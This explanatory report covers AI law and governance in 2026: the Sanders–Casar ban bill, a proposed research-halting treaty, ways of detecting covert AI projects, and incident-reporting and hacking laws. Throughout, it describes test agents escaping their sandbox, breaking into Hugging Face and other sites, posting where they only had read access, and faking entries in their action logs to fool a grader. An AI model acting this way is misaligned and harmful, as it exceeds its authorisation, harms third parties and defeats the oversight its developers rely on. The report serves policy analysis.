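Hardware can also make a project illegal. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and forbids people to use a chip they know was exported illegally. A developer can therefore break American law by training a harmless chatbot on smuggled chips, even though it could legally train a dangerous model on properly licensed ones.

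Enforcement has been slow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents reportedly spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. After lawyers for the chipmaker Nvidia contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department, which says it followed proper procedure, added Megaspeed to its export blacklist only in November 2026. That month it also issued a rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers use restricted chips without smuggling, by renting them in data centres abroad.

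Stealing trade secrets is also a crime, as Linwei Ding's conviction shows. So is helping someone build a biological weapon, with or without AI.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits several uses of AI, such as scoring people's social behaviour or inferring the emotions of workers and pupils. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the bans apply to selling, deploying or using these systems. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A company may therefore build software that reads office workers' emotions, though it may not sell it to their employer. The Act separately exempts models made and used only for scientific research.

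That exemption makes sense for a product that can do harm only once customers have it. It fits agents less well, because the ones that attacked Hugging Face did their damage before release. Lawyers could argue over whether a test that accidentally reaches the real internet counts as testing in real-world conditions.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would make some AI research a crime wherever its chips and data came from. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Sanders and Casar's summary from about three weeks earlier, *The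 Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, so the sponsors narrowed the definition before introducing the bill.

The bill would also pause work on less powerful systems. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover any system trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a threshold the government would adjust every year. About 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform that many operations in a month. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet released.

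The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Because the pause has no fixed end date, an administration could prolong it by not hiring staff. Afterwards, developers would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

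Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that some company decision-makers, and individuals working outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations of the proposed law. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that companies could be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

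The bill has poor prospects, though they have improved a little. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* gave it little chance in a Republican Congress. In November the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They still lack the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and are well short of the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a presidential veto. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill also lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

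Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better ones. He thinks some Republicans might support it. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to take the milder approach of making developers disclose such work and submit to audits.

### A treaty that would restrict research

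A national ban leaves other countries free to carry on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, has drafted a treaty to deal with this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

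The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. DeepSeek-R1 and the larger gpt-oss model, trained with about four and five times the treaty's limit, would have been illegal under the treaty but outside the bill's pause. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring them all into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

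Counting chips would not be enough, because better methods let the same chips do more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years' worth of ordinary progress. A new kind of method might need far less. The treaty would therefore ban research that advances frontier models or makes cheating harder to detect, such as work on training a model across many scattered computers. It would explicitly allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

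Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They are prepared for the halt to last decades. Their case depends almost entirely on how large the risk is. The treaty will seem wildly disproportionate to a reader who puts the risk at one in a million, but may seem too permissive to one who puts it at 10 per cent. Scher and colleagues also concede that no government is currently willing to sign it.

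### Vague laws, free inquiry and work that moves

The best objection to the American bill is that it doesn't make clear what it bans. Besides superintelligence, it prohibits any system with a "precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill lists six such traits and that any one of them makes a system illegal. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. By that description, the bill would outlaw models that developers already have.

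Reason opposes regulation of this kind on principle, but its reading of the text is hard to dismiss. People facing 20 years in prison should be able to work out in advance whether they are committing a crime. The ban on possession adds to the uncertainty. Another listed trait is the ability to deceive humans, so the wording could cover a student who trains a small model to lie in order to test a lie detector. Britain's law on abuse imagery avoided this problem by providing for authorised testers. Not all critics oppose regulation. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised Sanders and Casar for acting but told Roll Call that it wanted "a more measured approach".

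The treaty's limits on computing are much clearer than its research ban, because anyone can compare the amount of computing used in a training run with the limit. The research ban has the same problem as the bill, because nobody can say beforehand which idea will make models more capable.

Restricting ideas also threatens free inquiry. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. AI would be harder to keep secret than bomb design because so many people study it and its methods are also used in medicine, translation and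 chatbots.

Scher (2026) acknowledges in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that governments could misuse the means of enforcing a research ban, such as monitoring researchers' computers and requiring review of papers before publication, for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. The treaty needs both democracies and dictatorships to sign, and these powers would be dangerous in either but worse in a dictatorship.

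If one country bans the work, others can continue it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. That is a good argument against relying on a national ban for long, though people could still use the six months to repair software or build better containment. Casar's bill would direct the government to seek international agreements but would start the pause without waiting for them.

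Some research could also continue in secret. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but stresses that the figure is speculative. A large fall is plausible because most people obey laws and investors avoid financing crimes. The remaining researchers would be those least worried about breaking rules. They would be unlikely to report an accident, and no outside evaluator would test their models.

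### How illegal biology came to light

In biology, people often discover forbidden work by luck. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, saw a garden hose running out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed biology laboratory with about a thousand mice and many vials, some labelled with the names of pathogens such as HIV. Federal health officials inspected it about five months later and reported no select agents, but congressional investigators criticised them for relying on labels instead of testing the vials. Prosecutors said one man ran the site and charged him over mislabelled medical tests and false statements, but not over the pathogens.

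In January 2026, more than three years after Harper saw the hose, police and the FBI followed a tip to a Las Vegas house linked to the same man and found refrigerators and more vials. He was already in custody, but investigators had missed this second site for years despite having a known suspect.

He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, kept a much more sophisticated project quiet. He began assembling a team in 2016 to edit the genes of human embryos, and forged an ethics approval. In November 2018 a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found the trial in a public register, shortly before He planned to announce it. Twin girls had already been born. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and at least one had known about the pregnancy since April, but none spoke out publicly. A Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

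The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. Western governments suspected this, especially after the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, but they learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one institute, defected to Britain. Russia's president admitted to the programme in 1992.

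A project can stay secret even with a large staff. The programme had 30,000 employees and stayed secret for well over a decade. If each employee had had a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them did so that year would have been about 95 per cent, so the real chance per person must have been far lower. Most employees knew only their own part of the work, few could travel, and informing foreigners was treason.

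A building officer, a tipster, a journalist and a defector discovered these projects; biosafety inspectors found none of them. These are only the cases that came to light, so they probably make secret work look easier to find than it is.

### Chips and electricity

A secret AI project would not necessarily be illegal, since companies already keep models to themselves for months. But a government that had signed a treaty, or that feared a rival's programme, would want to know whether it could find a secret project. A large building full of chips is the easiest thing to look for. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them as they came to see AI as a military matter.

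The table gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easily governments could find groups of chips of various sizes. The power figures assume about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. The last column shows how long it would take before that many chips could do what 100,000 can do today, if the computing needed kept falling by two-thirds each year.

| H100 chips | Power | How easy to find | Years until they match 100,000 today |
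|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Easy | 0 |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably fairly easy | About 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear | About 4 |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | Probably difficult | About 6 |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | Difficult | About 8 |

At the top of the table, satellites can see the building and the electricity company knows the customer. At the bottom, the chips use about as much power as 20 American homes and could fit in a back room. The trend towards needing less computing for the same result may not continue for eight years, and a successful research ban would slow it. Even so, about four years of ordinary progress would move a project from the row where detection is easy to the one where Scher and colleagues are unsure about it. This is why the treaty includes a ban on research as well as a count of chips.

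Research is already harder to find than training. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. He calls groups of chips that small "effectively undetectable". However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips. Inspectors could notice an unfamiliar training method if the team borrowed those chips from a monitored data centre, but not if it had its own hidden data centre.

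Records of chip sales would help officials find a hidden data centre if they were accurate, but smuggling makes them unreliable. The Megaspeed investigation took a long time even though officials knew which company to investigate, and a treaty would require them to find companies they had never heard of.

### Staff and informants

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, few enough that an intelligence agency could notice where many of them work. A halt in publication can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. This method would work less well in AI, because the leading companies already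 publish little about how they train their models.

Informants need a reason to take the risk. Scher proposes a reward scheme modelled on the American financial regulator's, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Inspectors could then, in principle, follow up a tip. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

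Suppose that a government has three ways to find a secret project: tracing chips, monitoring electricity use and listening to informants. If each has a 30 per cent chance of success in a year, and their results are independent, the chance that the project stays hidden for a year is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. The chance that it stays hidden for two years is about 12 per cent, so three methods that each usually fail in a given year would together probably find a project that lasted two years.

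But the three detection methods may not be independent. A state running its own secret project could falsify the chip records, supply the electricity from a military base and lock up informants. If the three methods always failed together, the project would have a 70 per cent chance of staying hidden for one year and a 49 per cent chance of staying hidden for two. The original figures therefore apply much better to a company hiding from its own government than to a government hiding from its rivals.

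A quick project is also more likely to finish undetected. On the independent figures, one that needed only three months would have about a 77 per cent chance of doing so. Discovery would then come too late to prevent the model from existing, as it did to prevent He's experiment.

Progress in AI could weaken two of the methods. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs, and AI systems that do the research reduce the number of people who might inform on it. If those changes cut the chance of finding a project to 10 per cent through chips and 10 per cent through informants, it would have a 57 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year, up from 34 per cent. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. The West learned more from Pasechnik's defection than from years of watching Soviet buildings,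 and a project staffed mostly by copies of a model would have far fewer people who could inform on it as he did.

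## What does the law require of AI developers when something gets out?

The companies whose agents broke into other organisations in 2026 were not hiding secret projects, and each eventually admitted what had happened, but it is much less clear that any law required them to. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents. Three American states have since passed reporting laws. But in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think-tank CEPA, Fischer and Presta (2026) point out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out.

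### One template in three states

California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause would begin. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Normally every three months, they must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company.

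The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

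Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", and there are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

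New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily revised version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The revised text is New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents got back onto the open internet. It went further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template.

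The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

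| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at the state's universities exempt | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
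| Which events count | The four kinds listed above | Same | Same | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
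| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Covered | Disputed for tests before release |
| Audits | None required | None required | Yearly, from 2028 | Code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | None in the Act itself | Same as California | EU whistleblower law, since August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
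| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a violation in California. The state reporting duty covers every developer above the computing threshold, but the penalties apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. A well-funded start-up could therefore train a frontier model, ignore the duty and owe no fine under these laws.

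The audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also has a gap. The auditor must check compliance with the section on frameworks and public disclosures, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. Nothing in the Act requires the auditor to check that the company reported every incident, though an auditor would probably still look at incidents because the framework has to explain how the company identifies and responds to them.

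### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

Only California's law was in force in July 2026. The break-in hurt nobody, OpenAI did not mention any copying of weights in its account, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That rules out the first three kinds of incident fairly easily, even though hundreds of agents had carried out a cyberattack that no person had ordered.

The fourth kind, deception, is harder to dismiss. Some agents faked entries in the records of their own actions, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the fake entries were aimed at an automated grader, not at people. A state lawyer would have to argue that the grader was part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring" and that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The second argument seems easier to make. Fischer and Presta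 are right to conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition, but whether this one met it is arguable.

The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report in California, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. The state will publish anonymised totals every year, starting in January 2027.

If the break-in had counted, OpenAI would have met any of the deadlines if they ran from 20 July, when it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It might not have if they ran from 27 June, when staff saw agents getting into other systems. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, while New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. New York's wording is better because a company can't postpone the deadline by being slow to draw the obvious conclusion.

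The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many terms in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. Fischer and Presta, citing an analysis in Lawfare, write that the definition arguably doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack, which caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and infringed no fundamental right. The European Commission's guidance does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

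One could also argue the opposite. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so the answer might depend on what was in the private datasets the agents opened. "Serious harm to property" could also include the cost of rebuilding compromised servers, although the Act sets no monetary threshold.

The Act exempts research and testing before release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts therefore think the Act doesn't apply to models still under test. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which he said had happened with Hugging Face.

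The official's reading makes practical sense, since an exemption for research seems a poor reason to ignore what happens outside the research. But it means a test can lose its exemption because of how it turned out, even if the developer took the same precautions as in a test that stayed exempt. The Commission may have an easier argument for the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already public and so was not obviously being tested "before" it reached the market.

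### Would a company have to report stolen weights?

If a foreign intelligence agency copied the weights of an unreleased frontier model and the developer discovered this a week later, all three states would require the developer to report the theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The theft almost certainly would not have killed or injured anyone by then, so the developer could keep quiet, and the state would not learn of the theft while there was still time to prepare.

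The duty might arise months later, if someone used the stolen model to hurt people. The developer would then need to know that the attackers had used its model and not an open-weight one, which could be very hard to tell. The injury condition therefore makes the law least effective against quiet, competent thieves, who are the most likely to be working for a government. It also excludes most harm from hacking, which causes financial loss far more often than injury.

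California's law has a wider definition in its whistleblower section, where a theft of weights counts if it causes death, injury, or "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition only helps decide which employees are protected, not what the company must report. An employee whose job is to deal with costly thefts of weights may therefore be protected as a whistleblower even though the employer has no duty to report those thefts.

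Europe's rules come closer to covering the theft. Under the code of practice, copying weights out of a company is a serious cybersecurity breach that signatories must report within five days, even if the model itself did the copying. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but Meta declined to in 2025. For a company that hasn't signed, the answer depends on whether a theft counts as "serious harm to property" under the Act when the owner still has the original. The company would probably argue that it doesn't, though it might argue that it does if it sued the thief.

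Laws written for other purposes may also lead to a report. A company listed on an American stock exchange must tell investors about a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to its business. This disclosure is meant to protect shareholders and gives a security agency little of what it would want to know, such as what the stolen model can do.

### What regulators have done so far

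Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes officials as saying that both companies told the Commission about the July incidents before going public. The Commission could do little at the time. The duties on developers had applied for a year, but Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains that the Commission's powers to investigate, order changes and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

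The AI Office used these powers within the month. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about how developers secure their models and monitor their use, as described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company can be fined just for giving a misleading answer. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

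A second OpenAI case came to light in September. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that, between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents used a German website for software developers as a message board. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. The agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, whose spokesman would not say when it arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay" or only once the researchers were about to publish.

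In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's break-ins. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, relaying a Euronews report, says the Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Accounts differ on whether this amounts to an investigation. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office has opened one, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*) that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings soon. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* gives the expected date as December 2026, or possibly January.

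Those proceedings may not depend on the definition of a serious incident, because Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address several large-scale risks, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyberattacks among them. This looks like the stronger case because the Commission would have to show only that OpenAI had handled a known risk badly, not that the harm to Hugging Face was serious. OpenAI has largely conceded that it missed warnings, but the Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption.

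An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised, saying that it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The state laws sensibly address this problem by letting a developer file a short first report and amend it later.

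In September 2026, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and it doesn't have to prove that a company meant to cause harm. That could make it better suited to these cases than a prosecutor.

### Why hacking laws fit an agent badly

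The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If an OpenAI employee had stolen credentials, broken into Hugging Face and copied its private code, a prosecutor would have a simple case. When an AI agent does the same thing, the prosecutor has to find a person who intended the break-in.

The agent can't be the defendant, because the law applies to people and companies. Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. That would be damning in an employee's emails, but courts have no established way to treat a model's written reasoning as its developer's state of mind. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack a test program, not Hugging Face. In Irregular's tests, the models had been told that their targets were simulated, and nobody has suggested that the staff knew otherwise.

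Parts of the Act punish people who cause damage recklessly, but only if they first accessed the computer intentionally. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July, after agents had taken over a shared service, may have been reckless, but it was not a decision to enter Hugging Face's servers. A prosecutor might have a stronger case against a company that kept running the same test after several break-ins, because courts can sometimes treat a person who knows that a result is practically certain as intending it. Courts seem unlikely to extend that reasoning to a first accident.

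Fischer and Presta say that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack, which is roughly true of criminal law but too strong for civil law. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence without proving intent, by arguing that a reasonable developer would have isolated its tests properly. Its main difficulty would be that American courts often refuse to compensate financial losses in negligence cases when nobody was hurt and nothing physical was damaged.

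The state AI laws would not help an injured party much. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits for violations of the new rules, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalties. The laws do leave existing rights to sue in place. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, which could matter a great deal when a supplier had set up the test.

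### Sending weights abroad

Theft of weights by a foreign government is already a crime, whether or not the developer reports it. Export controls apply when the company itself sends the weights to another country. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that for the first time required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It used the threshold of 10^26 operations that California later adopted. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open-weight ones, and it gave broad exceptions to companies from the United States and its close allies.

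In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Under the general export rules, an American company still can't knowingly send technology to a foreign weapons programme or to a buyer under sanctions. Published technology is largely outside those rules, so anyone in the world may download an open-weight model. Since May 2025, enforcement has concentrated on chips.

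Withdrawing the 2025 rule probably made little difference to theft, since people stealing a model wouldn't have applied for a licence anyway. It matters more when a company wants to store a frontier model in a foreign data centre to serve customers there. Under the rule, the government could have made good security at that site a condition of the licence. Without the rule, the company mostly decides how well to protect the copy.

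### Did developers write rules to suit themselves?

Critics of the state laws can cite reports of industry influence. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that California's bill became law after significant changes sought by AI developers, and that New York's governor then proposed replacing the state's stricter bill with nearly the same text as California's. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes in New York followed pressure from the technology industry. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

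An earlier version of the New York bill, available on the State Senate's website, defines a "safety incident" to include the theft or escape of a frontier model's weights, and a model acting on its own in ways no user requested. The event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but nobody had to be killed or injured. Both the Hugging Face break-in and the theft by a foreign agency would very probably have qualified, but the version that became law doesn't clearly cover either. Lobbying may not be the only reason for the change, but the result suited the developers.

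The case for letting developers set their own precautions is that legislators know too little to write detailed rules, while the companies have much of the expertise. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), defends California's law as a way to reduce both the risk of entrenching bad rules by acting early and the risk of leaving people exposed by waiting. Under the law, developers design and publish their precautions, and the state collects evidence for better rules later. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so critics may question its independence. But the report does not simply argue the industry's case, since it also says that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

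That defence works well for the frameworks but badly for the incident definition, because a state can't learn from incidents that nobody has to report. California's law provides for a yearly review of its definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident. New York's regulator has more freedom, since it may consider additional reporting requirements without waiting for new legislation.

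Developers could fairly object that a broad definition would bury officials in trivial reports, because agents under test often do small things that nobody authorised. A rule that covered only unauthorised access to outsiders' systems and any theft of frontier weights would produce few reports. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which models had got into other organisations' systems. A narrow rule would also be easy to understand, because a company wouldn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe before deciding whether to file.

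Each of the three states would let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own, and Congress could override the state laws altogether. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, practically the same as the states'. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill from the one that passed, set its threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion. Thresholds like these are reasonable for deciding which disasters a company must plan for, but if Congress used them to decide which incidents a company must report, the government would hear about a dangerous weakness only after the disaster.

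Another proposal, the *Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* of November 2026, is modeled on nuclear and biosafety rules and assigns hazard levels. A biology laboratory that handles a level 4 virus in a level 2 room has broken the rules even if nothing escapes. Under a similar law for AI, OpenAI's test could have been a violation when it restarted with inadequate isolation on 7 July, regardless of how badly Hugging Face was hurt. Assigning the levels would be difficult, because a developer often learns how dangerous a model is only by running the tests that the level is supposed to govern.

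## Who inside an AI company can stop a dangerous experiment?

OpenAI needed nobody's permission to restart its hacking tests on 7 July 2026. AI developers generally decide for themselves whether to begin a risky experiment and when to stop or restart it. At OpenAI, which published a lot about its procedures in 2026, a single researcher or even an automated monitor can now stop a run. Within the company, only the board can overrule a chief executive who wants to continue, and doing so is much harder than stopping a run.

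### Safety levels borrowed from biology

Most large AI developers have a written policy on when a model is too dangerous to train or release without extra protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by METR. Anthropic published the first such policy that September and modelled it loosely on the four biosafety levels. A chess program would be at AI Safety Level 1, and the chatbots of the time were at level 2. Level 3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later. Each level required tighter security and stricter limits on use than the one below. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the protections were ready.

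Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on regular risk reports and a published plan for improving safeguards. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop on their own, the least careful ones set the pace. That is a real problem, but under the new rule Anthropic is least likely to pause in a close race, when every company is most tempted to skimp on safety. Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a similar clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

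### One training run, from threshold to sign-off

Suppose that OpenAI is training a model and early tests suggest that it is becoming very good at hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release if a model reaches the "High" threshold, and during training as well if it reaches "Critical", because a Critical model could do serious damage without being released. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

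The researchers also need a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough to go ahead. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case.

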